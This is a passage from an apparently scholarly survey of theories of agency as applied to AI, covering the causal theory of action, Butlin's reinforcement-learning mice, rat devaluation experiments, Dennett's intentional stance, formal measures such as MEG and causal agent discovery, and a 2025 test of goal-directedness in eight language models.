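A defender of the theory has to say what separates these chains from normal ones. She can't just say that the agent controls the normal ones, because control is what the theory has to explain. Davidson doubted that anyone could solve the problem, and suggested treating the conditions as necessary for agency but not sufficient. Others have kept trying, and one popular proposal is that the intention must guide the movement as it happens, which the climber's intention doesn't do.

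Software can have the same fault. Suppose a program has the goal of deleting a file, and its planning uses so much memory that the computer crashes and destroys the file. The goal caused the destruction, but the program didn't carry out its plan. So finding a goal in an AI system and a result that matches it isn't enough to show that the system acted for a reason.

### Practical knowledge

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), also explained action in terms of intentional action, but she denied that reasons are causes. Her test for whether an action is intentional is whether a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) gives the example of a man who is sketching. If asked why he is moving his pencil, he can say that he is drawing a robot, and if asked why he is drawing a robot, he can say that he is expressing his enthusiasm for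 the technology. He can answer because he has what Anscombe called practical knowledge. He knows what he is doing and can explain why, both without observing himself, whereas a bystander would have to watch his hand to find out.

Zhang and Varshney deny that AI systems can take part in this practice. They argue that people learn to give reasons among others who share an understanding of what things mean, and that an AI system can only simulate doing so because it isn't conscious. These conditions are much stronger than the requirement that the sketcher know what he is doing without observation. They also assume, without argument, that AI systems aren't conscious.

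The requirement to know without observation gives a better reason for doubt. When an AI agent explains an earlier step, the model produces a plausible explanation from the text in which the harness recorded that step, much as a bystander could, and this looks a lot like observation. But the same text often contains the plan that the later steps follow, in which case the explanation may draw on what actually guided the behaviour. People also know their own reasons less reliably than they tend to think. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described numerous experiments in which participants gave reasons they couldn't have acted on. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people report their reasons by interpreting themselves, though they thought these reports are often correct.

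### Endorsing one's reasons

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. The wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. Frankfurt says that a person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her. Christine Korsgaard similarly requires that an agent be able to represent its reasons as reasons. The employee does this when she asks whether wanting more money is a good enough reason to pad her claim.

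Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes behaviour without this ability. An unreflective action can happen because it is in fact reasonable, even if the agent cares only about the outcome and can't care whether the action is reasonable. An action done for reasons happens because the agent takes it to be reasonable.

David Velleman thinks the need for endorsement shows a flaw in the standard theory. A person can always disown the desire that moves her, so being moved by it doesn't establish that she took part. Alfred Mele replies that she does take part, only in a defective way, and that the theory isn't meant to describe human action at its best. Mele seems right, at least if the question is what makes something an agent at all. If agency required endorsement, toddlers and dogs would never act. Frankfurt was describing persons, and he assumed that there are also agents that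 aren't persons.

Endorsement may also be easier to build than it sounds. A programmer could add a component that checks the expense program's goals against company policy and blocks any that conflict. The program would then have something like second-order desires. One could object that this second layer is just more program, but in 1975 Gary Watson made much the same objection to Frankfurt's account of people. He argued that second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should count as more the person's own than the others.

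### Whether machines have beliefs and desires

On the standard theory, a machine that can't have beliefs and desires can't be an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that there are good reasons to think many AI systems have both. It defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states.

One type of software seems to fit the theory by design. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes programs, based partly on Bratman's philosophy, that store beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data. Such a program generates possible desires, discards those that its beliefs make unrealistic, turns the rest into intentions and acts on them. For example, an expense program might store "the hotel charge exceeds the cap" as a belief and "the claim is paid"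 as a desire. *Active Inference* (2026) describes systems that encode preferences as probabilities, assigning higher probabilities to the observations they favour. It argues that these systems fit Davidson's theory because they choose actions by combining their preferences with their beliefs about the world.

But calling a piece of data a "belief" doesn't show that it is one, since a programmer could rename every "belief" as "item 17" and the software would run exactly as before. Someone who thinks these are real beliefs has to show that the data represent something, and the definitions in *Can AI systems have free will?* may make this too easy. A thermostat seems to meet them, much as it arguably met List and Pettit's conditions for an agent. One could tighten the definitions by requiring, as Anscombe and Davidson did, that an agent be able to use the contents of its beliefs and desires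 as premises in reasoning. A thermostat can only use its reading to switch the heating on or off, whereas an AI agent that has looked up the hotel cap can use the figure to flag a claim or to suggest a cheaper hotel for the next trip.

Desires may be harder to establish than beliefs. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a system trained with rewards may not adopt the rewarded result as its goal, so its desires can't be inferred from its designers' intentions. The paper concludes that AI systems are agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. Most defenders of the standard theory require that a system actually have beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* responds that if ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps explain its behaviour, this is at least good evidence that it has them.

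Davidson had a different reason for excluding machines. In 1982 he held that only humans have beliefs, because having beliefs requires competence in a language. Someone who wants to exclude language models for this reason has to explain why the models' fluency doesn't amount to competence.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Patrick Butlin argues that some machines act for reasons. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the current state and produces an action. It then receives a numerical reward and a description of the next state. It learns to collect as much reward as possible over time.

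Suppose such a program controls a simulated mouse. The left door leads to an empty room, where a second door leads to cheese, worth 10. The right door leads straight to bread, worth 1.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each state but keeps no record of where the actions lead. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one such method, Q-learning, which keeps correcting the stored values. With a learning rate α, which sets the size of each correction, the rule is:

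new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in state s, R is the reward that followed, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every value start at 0. The first time the mouse goes left and finds the cheese, the value of the second door rises to 5. The left door stays at 0, because it led only to an empty room. The next time, the left door leads to a room whose best action is worth 5, so the left door's value rises to 2.25. With enough practice, the left door settles at 9 and the right door at 1, and the mouse goes left.

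A model-based learner stores that the left door leads to an empty room, the second door to cheese, and the right door to bread. It separately stores how much cheese and bread are worth. When it has to choose, it calculates that going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it goes left as well.

Now suppose the mouse eats spoiled cheese somewhere else, and cheese becomes worth 0. The model-based learner calculates 0 for the left door and 1 for the right, and goes right on its next trip. The model-free learner's values for the doors haven't changed, so it still goes left. With the numbers above, it makes six fruitless trips before the value of the left door falls below 1. According to *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, model-based learning has the advantage of letting a learner adapt to new goals without trial and error, as it does here.

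Butlin holds that even the model-free learner is an agent in a minimal sense, because it has learned to go through the left door for the sake of a later reward. He doesn't count AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones, as an agent in this sense. AlexNet's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it can't learn to produce a label for the sake of something later.

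In a 2023 article that Dung discusses, Butlin makes a stronger claim about model-based learners. These learners represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and they choose on that basis. Butlin says they therefore act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals", which he takes to be acting for reasons. For example, the fact that the left door leads to cheese counts in favour of going left, given that the program values cheese. The model-free learner doesn't represent this fact and has only a high number attached to the left door.

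### The outcome devaluation experiment

Psychologists had found a way to test animals for much the same difference long before. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then devalued the pellets for one group by letting the rats eat them without access to the lever and injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group also became ill, but their illness was not paired with eating the pellets. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but this no longer produced food.

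The test had to be run without food, because pellets would have let the rats learn from scratch that pressing led to something nasty, as the model-free mouse eventually learns about the left door. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. The rats that had become ill from the pellets did press less than the others. Psychologists call behavior that depends in this way on the outcome's current value goal-directed control. Under habitual control, the situation triggers the response regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

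Rats are capable of both habitual and goal-directed action. Adams found in 1982 that after much longer training, rats were less sensitive to devaluation. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a clear case of habit in rats that had learned which of two levers to press in response to which signal. Some of them became ill from the pellets and ate fewer, but in a test without food they still pressed about as much as the healthy rats, and mostly on the correct lever. They pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports goal-directed action in rats that had two levers for earning different foods. The rats ate their fill of one food before a five-minute test in which neither lever produced anything. During the test, they pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten.

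These results support Butlin's distinction, because a habit and a goal-directed action can look identical until the value of the outcome changes. The results also fit the standard theory quite well, because a rat under goal-directed control has something like a belief about the lever and something like a desire for the pellets, and both affect what it does. But the experiments don't establish that a rat can see anything as a reason.

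A similar test on an AI agent would be harder to interpret. If the employer writes to the expense program that it no longer wants a certain claim, and the program stops working on that claim, this might be goal-directed control. But the message is also a new input, and a system that had merely learned to stop after such messages would do the same. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's test, by contrast, got no signal at the lever that anything had changed.

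### Whether the reasons belong to the system

Dung replies that Butlin has described goal-directed control and that intentional agency requires more. When a person reaches for a cup, her motor system predicts the path of her hand, compares it with the intended path and makes corrections. She isn't aware of these calculations and can't reflect on them. Dung argues that if choosing behaviour by calculating its outcomes were enough, movements that depend on such processes might count as intentional actions. He concludes that the states that cause an action must be reasons for the system itself.

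Dung proposes that a system has intentional agency if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. On the account of belief he takes from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, beliefs are states that carry information, combine flexibly with each other and with different motives, and change in response to new evidence. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs. The main obstacle would then be the ability to reflect on reasons.

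This objection to Butlin is weaker than it may seem. Dung says the two conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way. A model-based learner that can't reflect may therefore still have reasons of its own. The learner also differs from the motor system. A person has no access to the part of her that does motor calculations, so those calculations aren't her reasons. The simulated mouse's program isn't part of a larger agent, so there is nobody else for its reasons to belong to, though Dung could answer that perhaps they belong to nobody.

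Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action, so the disagreement is partly about which concept to use. Knowing whether a system has goal-directed control is enough to predict whether it will change course when an outcome loses its value. Someone who wants to argue with the system about whether its goal is worth pursuing needs to know whether it can reflect.

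### Human and AI agency according to Chai and Railton

Chai and Railton, who updated their working paper in July 2026, don't make reflection a condition of agency. They list seven capacities that work together to let a system pursue goals:

1. Representation of its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours available to it.
2. Goal-directedness, meaning that it has or can acquire goals and uses its resources to pursue them.
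3. Expectation, which assigns an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making, which selects and starts a behaviour on that basis or another.
5. Planning and self-monitoring over a series of actions.
6. Learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened.
7. Autonomy, the ability to do all this more or less without outside control.

The first four are close to Butlin's account of a model-based learner, in which representation plays the role of belief and goals play the role of desire. Chai and Railton reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agency, along with capacities such as episodic memory, emotion and self-regulation by norms. They treat all of these as matters of degree, so even a sponge larva that swims towards the light has some claim to be an agent.

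Humans and other natural agents can change their ultimate goals as well as their plans, whereas current AI agents mostly choose only the sub-goals and the means. An AI agent asked to buy someone a cinema ticket might check showtimes, read reviews and consider the person's tastes without being told to, but the person chose the goal of seeing a film. Chai and Railton think it is an open question how close systems built on language models can get to genuine logical reasoning. They also say that chatbots lack a unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

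Chai and Railton don't think that lacking a unified self rules out agency. They think neural networks could in principle acquire models of themselves and use them to assess which of their own processes tend to cause harm. This would serve some of the functions of reflection without full self-consciousness. They also compare AI agents to companies, which pursue goals and follow or violate norms although they have no single mind. The comparison makes it plausible that an agent doesn't need a unified self. It is less helpful on endorsement, because a company's directors can discuss its reasons and reject them, whereas the people who supervise the expense program may be the only ones who can scrutinize its reasons in this way.

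## Agency as goal-directed behaviour that can be measured

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether something has goals without finding beliefs or desires inside it. An observer treats the thing as if it were rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In his view, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and goals.

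Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, in which one predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, and the design stance, in which one predicts that it will do what it was designed to do. In principle, one could predict what the expense program will do with a rejected hotel bill by calculating the voltages in a processor, but nobody could finish the calculation. It is much quicker to take the intentional stance and assume that the program is trying to get the claim accepted and knows about the nightly cap.

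Dennett thought goals were more than useful fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. A log of a thousand filed claims might run to hundreds of pages, while "it resubmits each claim until the system accepts it" takes one line and captures most of what happened. Anyone who ignores the goal misses this pattern in the log.

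Dennett didn't say exactly how well the intentional stance has to predict a system's behaviour, or which other methods of prediction it has to outperform. Several groups of AI researchers have since tried to make these criteria precise, which matters to anyone who shares Carnap's preference for exact concepts.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do what is best for that goal. A device explanation gives a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs and mentions no goal. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent:

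P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The terms on the right are likelihoods, the probabilities that each explanation gives to the observed behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is one day of the expense program's choices. If the agent explanation gives these choices a probability of 0.02 and the device explanation gives them 0.001, the probability that the program is an agent is 0.02 / 0.021, or about 0.95. An engineer then notices that the program seems to be following a fixed checklist, and this better device explanation gives the same choices a probability of 0.05. The probability that the program is an agent falls to 0.02 / 0.07, or about 0.29, although the program hasn't changed.

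To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a simulated grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and took an optimal step most of the time. The calculation averaged over the four balloons and over different error rates. Under the device explanation, a table determined the triangle's next step from only its previous step and what was directly in front of it. The calculation averaged over all of the about 280 trillion possible tables and over less reliable versions of them.

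The results below are negative logarithms of the likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. A gap of 7 corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
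| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

Most of these verdicts match what people would probably think. The triangle that took 66 steps counts as an agent despite its detours, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple table would have got it there. But the triangle that changed its destination counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed for an occasional change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent explanation's score rose from 30.3 to 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation's. Another weakness is that the method has to divide all the probability between the two explanations even when neither predicts the behaviour well. This is why the random triangle comes out as a device with a probability of 0.92.

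In the general version of their theory, Orseau and colleagues penalise long explanations. A device that takes ℓ bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves its weight. The device explanation therefore does not automatically win when someone knows how a system works, even though a complete copy of a program's code predicts its outputs perfectly. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, a network that reacts to the position on the board without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a very long list of numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter, so the intentional stance suits it well.

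The penalty only partly solves the problem, because a short program that works out the best moves for a goal is itself a device. One can therefore rewrite any agent explanation as a device explanation that is longer only by the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, which puts these rewritten explanations at a disadvantage.

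They accept that their probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows. This is reasonable for someone choosing how to predict a system, but it is a serious drawback for other purposes, such as writing liability rules. An engineer and an accountant could watch the same expense program, reason flawlessly, and disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

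*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. The method considers only what a system actually does, and the rock does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water. The paper adds that the method has trouble with systems that make only very simple choices, such as between left and right, because their behaviour is already so short to describe that a goal can't make the description any shorter.

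Their own definition is that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A company that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

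Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.30. The test has four steps:

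1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each variable, identify the mechanism behind it: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the odds of finding cheese on each side.
2. Change one mechanism, keep the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse switches to choosing left. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.
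3. Cut the choice off from its effects, for instance by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If the policy no longer responds to where the cheese is, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the result. If it still responds, something else explains the change.
4. Find the goal by cutting each outcome off from what it leads to. If the mouse gets cheese regardless of its position, it stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. Its interest in cheese doesn't depend on anything further, so cheese is the goal.

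The third step distinguishes agency from mere sensitivity. A column of mercury also changes length when somebody changes the temperature, but it would change just as much if nothing depended on its length.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system, and nothing else, if five assumptions hold. One assumption is that every agent always chooses optimally, which no real agent does. Another in effect rules out agents that share a goal. When a person and a robot assistant are both trying to satisfy the person's preferences, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. That would be a problem if an employee and an expense program were working on the same claim and someone needed to know which of them did what.

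Kenton and colleagues say that a program that has finished reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent. Its policy is normally fixed by then, so it would carry on as before if its actions started to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. This result is surprising, but they consider it an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

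Language models are harder to classify. A model's numbers usually stay fixed while people use it, which suggests that it isn't an agent either. But if the employer's system changes so that the "submit" button deletes claims, the expense program might read a notice on the page saying so and save its claims as drafts instead. It would then have adapted to a change in what its actions do, without being retrained. An accountant who reads the notice and stops pressing the button may always have been disposed to stop if she read such a notice. So if the program hasn't adapted because its policy, understood as the complete mapping from every possible text to every possible output, is unchanged, she may not have adapted either. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they can be told in words that the consequences of their actions have changed, and it seems fair to let the program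 qualify in the same way.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives only a yes or a no, and its answer can depend on how the researcher draws up the model. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes the mouse's policy and the other mechanisms as separate variables, but not if the model leaves them out. MacDermott and co-author Tom Everitt also helped write *Discovering Agents*, so they are partly criticising their own work.

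Their alternative measures goal-directedness by degree. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing that thing helps to predict its choices. To get predictions from a goal, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve each possible level of success, so that they assume nothing about the system except how successful it is. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, because entropy is a measure of randomness.

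For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing action d in situation s is proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]). Here E[U | d, s] is the average utility that the action would bring, and β says how strongly the system favours better actions. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is infinite, it always chooses the best action. With n possible actions, the measure is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

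The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the system's choice, and the second measures how well pure guessing would predict it.

MacDermott and colleagues work this out for another mouse, which can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, which means β is ln 2. The average logarithm of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

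The measure has some desirable properties. A system that acts at random scores 0, and any system scores 0 for a result it can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. Less obviously, if a system's actions can influence a later result only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later result. A researcher who suspects that a system has a goal for next week can therefore look for evidence in what it brings about tomorrow.

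More strangely, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. Its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, and the goal of getting cheese predicts it perfectly when β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such systems a negative score, but keep the simpler version.

They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a program has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them. A wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. They calculated each score twice, once for the reward that the environment gave and once for the reward that best explained the behaviour, which they searched for with a neural network.

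The first experiment made the program's steps increasingly random. When 10% of the steps were random, the program scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. The scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at 50%, and close to zero at 90%. A measure of goal-directedness should fall in this way, since a program that moves mostly at random can hardly be said to pursue a goal.

In the second experiment, the program always behaved optimally, but the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, because many other ways of behaving would also have succeeded. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed between 32 and 36 because the program always headed for the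 nearest goal squares, and a goal of only those squares explained its path better than the full goal did.

These environments are tiny, and the calculation may be impractical in larger ones. Even where it is practical, the score depends on which results a researcher decides to measure. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues note that we would therefore learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Conversely, a system with a goal that nobody thought to measure can get a misleadingly low score.

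### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

All three definitions require someone to make choices before calculating anything: which device explanations to consider, which variables to include, which results to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no definition could avoid this. They adapt four conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first making a commitment that is in some way arbitrary, and they call a complete set of such commitments a reference frame.

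The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that when a person holds a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, one can draw the boundary around the entire network, or around only its last few layers and treat the rest as environment. The choice affects the mathematics, including which policy is best. For the expense program, the boundary could even include the employee who approves each step.

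Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on how one models it. On this point, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that whether their test identifies an agent can depend on the choice of variables. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program with a fixed policy adapts in the sense that it responds differently to different inputs, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to the same input.

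Goals cause the most trouble, because anything that has outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward that is always zero is consistent with all possible behaviour, because everything the system does is then optimal. Abel and colleagues conclude that separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires an additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and that this principle is part of the frame.

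The argument about goals is weaker than it looks, because judging goals by how well they predict behaviour rules out trivial ones, such as a reward that is always zero. That reward is consistent with everything a system might do, so it can't be used to predict what the system will do. It always scores exactly 0 on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, because the most random way of achieving a constant reward is to act completely at random. Judging goals by prediction is a commitment too, but it isn't arbitrary for anyone who wants to make predictions.

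It also doesn't follow that every verdict about agency changes with the frame. Abel and colleagues claim that some systems, or most, meet a given condition in one frame and not in another, so other systems may get the same verdict in every frame that anyone would seriously propose. A person probably counts as an agent whether or not the frame includes her stick. So perhaps the argument shows that people should state their frame, rather than that agency is subjective. Speed also depends on a frame without being subjective. A passenger walking down the aisle of a moving train is moving slowly relative to the train and quickly relative to the ground.

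Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they give neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become a rule to choose the one that predicts or explains the most. This would help somewhat with defining agency, because people who disagree about the expense program could first check whether they have drawn the same boundary.

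### A test of eight language models

The measures so far have another problem if one wants to apply them to language models. A model that fails at a task may not have been pursuing the goal, or it may simply have been bad at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a goal that someone has given it. The formula is:

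GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_model is how well the model does on average, R_random is how well random choices would do, and R_full is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices would build a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would build an 18 cm one, and the model builds a 17 cm one, its score is 2/3. A model with weak abilities can still get a perfect score if it makes full use of them.

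The difficult part is estimating R_full, which the researchers did by testing each ability separately. Their tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically around 10% of the block's height, so averaging several measurements gives a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by a builder that made errors of that size for every block and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was R_full.

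There were three other main tasks. In one, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, step by step, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear in the updates it receives. The last task combines measuring the blocks, planning the towers and building them.

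In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

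The scores were low mainly because the models didn't measure enough. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, produced a sentence saying that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without taking them.

The score seems to capture something other than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than the other models when they had to plan the towers too, which lowered their scores. The models also ranked roughly the same across the four tasks. The ranking was similar in a separate test in which a tower of blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

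Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models were just struggling with longer texts. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once. Encouragement made only a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

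One reason not to read these scores as measurements of agency is that the formula assumes the model's goal is the one in the prompt, and measures only how fully the model pursues it. As Everitt and colleagues say, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, in which case a model that skips measurements could be pursuing a different goal quite effectively. Similarly, an employee who does the minimum because she would rather be at home has no less agency than her more diligent colleagues.

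The experiment also covers only one simple environment, and it tests models without the additional software that would make them agents. The researchers tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's responses. All eight models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The method is more useful than the scores because anyone who can break a task into parts can apply it to a newer model.

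### The thermostat objection

Critics often complain that definitions based on behaviour count a thermostat as an agent. Dennett embraces this conclusion and describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. The formal definitions differ on whether a thermostat is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". If the two explanations also predict the thermostat's behaviour equally well, the probability that it is an agent is around one half.

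MEG attributes goal-directedness more readily. Suppose a room is too cold half the time, and a thermostat turns the heating on always and only when it is. Mathematically, this is the same problem as the mouse that can tell where the cheese is, so the thermostat gets the same maximum score of 0.69. Scores for separate decisions add up, so after a thousand decisions the thermostat would have about 693. That is more than a Go program could score by making 100 moves with 250 options each time, which is at most about 552.

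This result makes sense because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal instead of acting at random, not as a measure of how much agency it has. After a thousand correct decisions, there is overwhelming evidence that the thermostat's behaviour is directed at the temperature, but that doesn't show that the thermostat has much agency. Everitt and colleagues' formula has a similar limitation, because a thermostat that does as well as its sensor and switch allow would get a perfect score and outscore most of the language models they tested.

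Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. We can add this test to MEG by using the version that allows negative scores and measuring again after the rewiring. The thermostat's score would drop from 0.69 to −0.69, whereas a mouse that learned to go the other way would keep its positive score. MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that testing systems under changed conditions could help separate true goals from apparent ones.

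A definition that excludes the thermostat in this way would also exclude Butlin's model-free mouse, whose stored values made it go through the left door, if the mouse could no longer learn. It would presumably also exclude many insects when their instincts misfire, such as the wasp that inspects her burrow dozens of times. Someone who wants a definition that covers simple animals may therefore prefer to count the thermostat as an agent with very little agency. That does no harm if the purpose is to predict behaviour, since nobody is likely to be misled about what a thermostat will do.

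Defenders of the standard theory would object even to a definition that classifies the thermostat correctly, because they treat behaviour as only evidence of agency. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree. They think that examining a network's internal workings could in principle reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour, but that the techniques are still too immature.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat isn't an agent on its own, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters had cooled rooms. The same could be true of an AI agent. If the employer's system changed and the expense program kept filing claims the old way until an engineer rewrote its instructions, only the program and the engineer together would count as an agent under the test.

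## Agency as self-maintenance or as social relation

A thermostat can pass some tests of goal-directed behaviour, but nothing happens to it if the room stays cold. Enactivists, who think of a mind as something a living body does rather than as a processor of information, conclude that such tests miss what makes something an agent. In their view, an agent has to keep itself in existence, and its most basic goals come from that need. Some sociologists and philosophers of technology reject the tests because they examine a system by itself, when they think its agency depends on its relations with the people around it.

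### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

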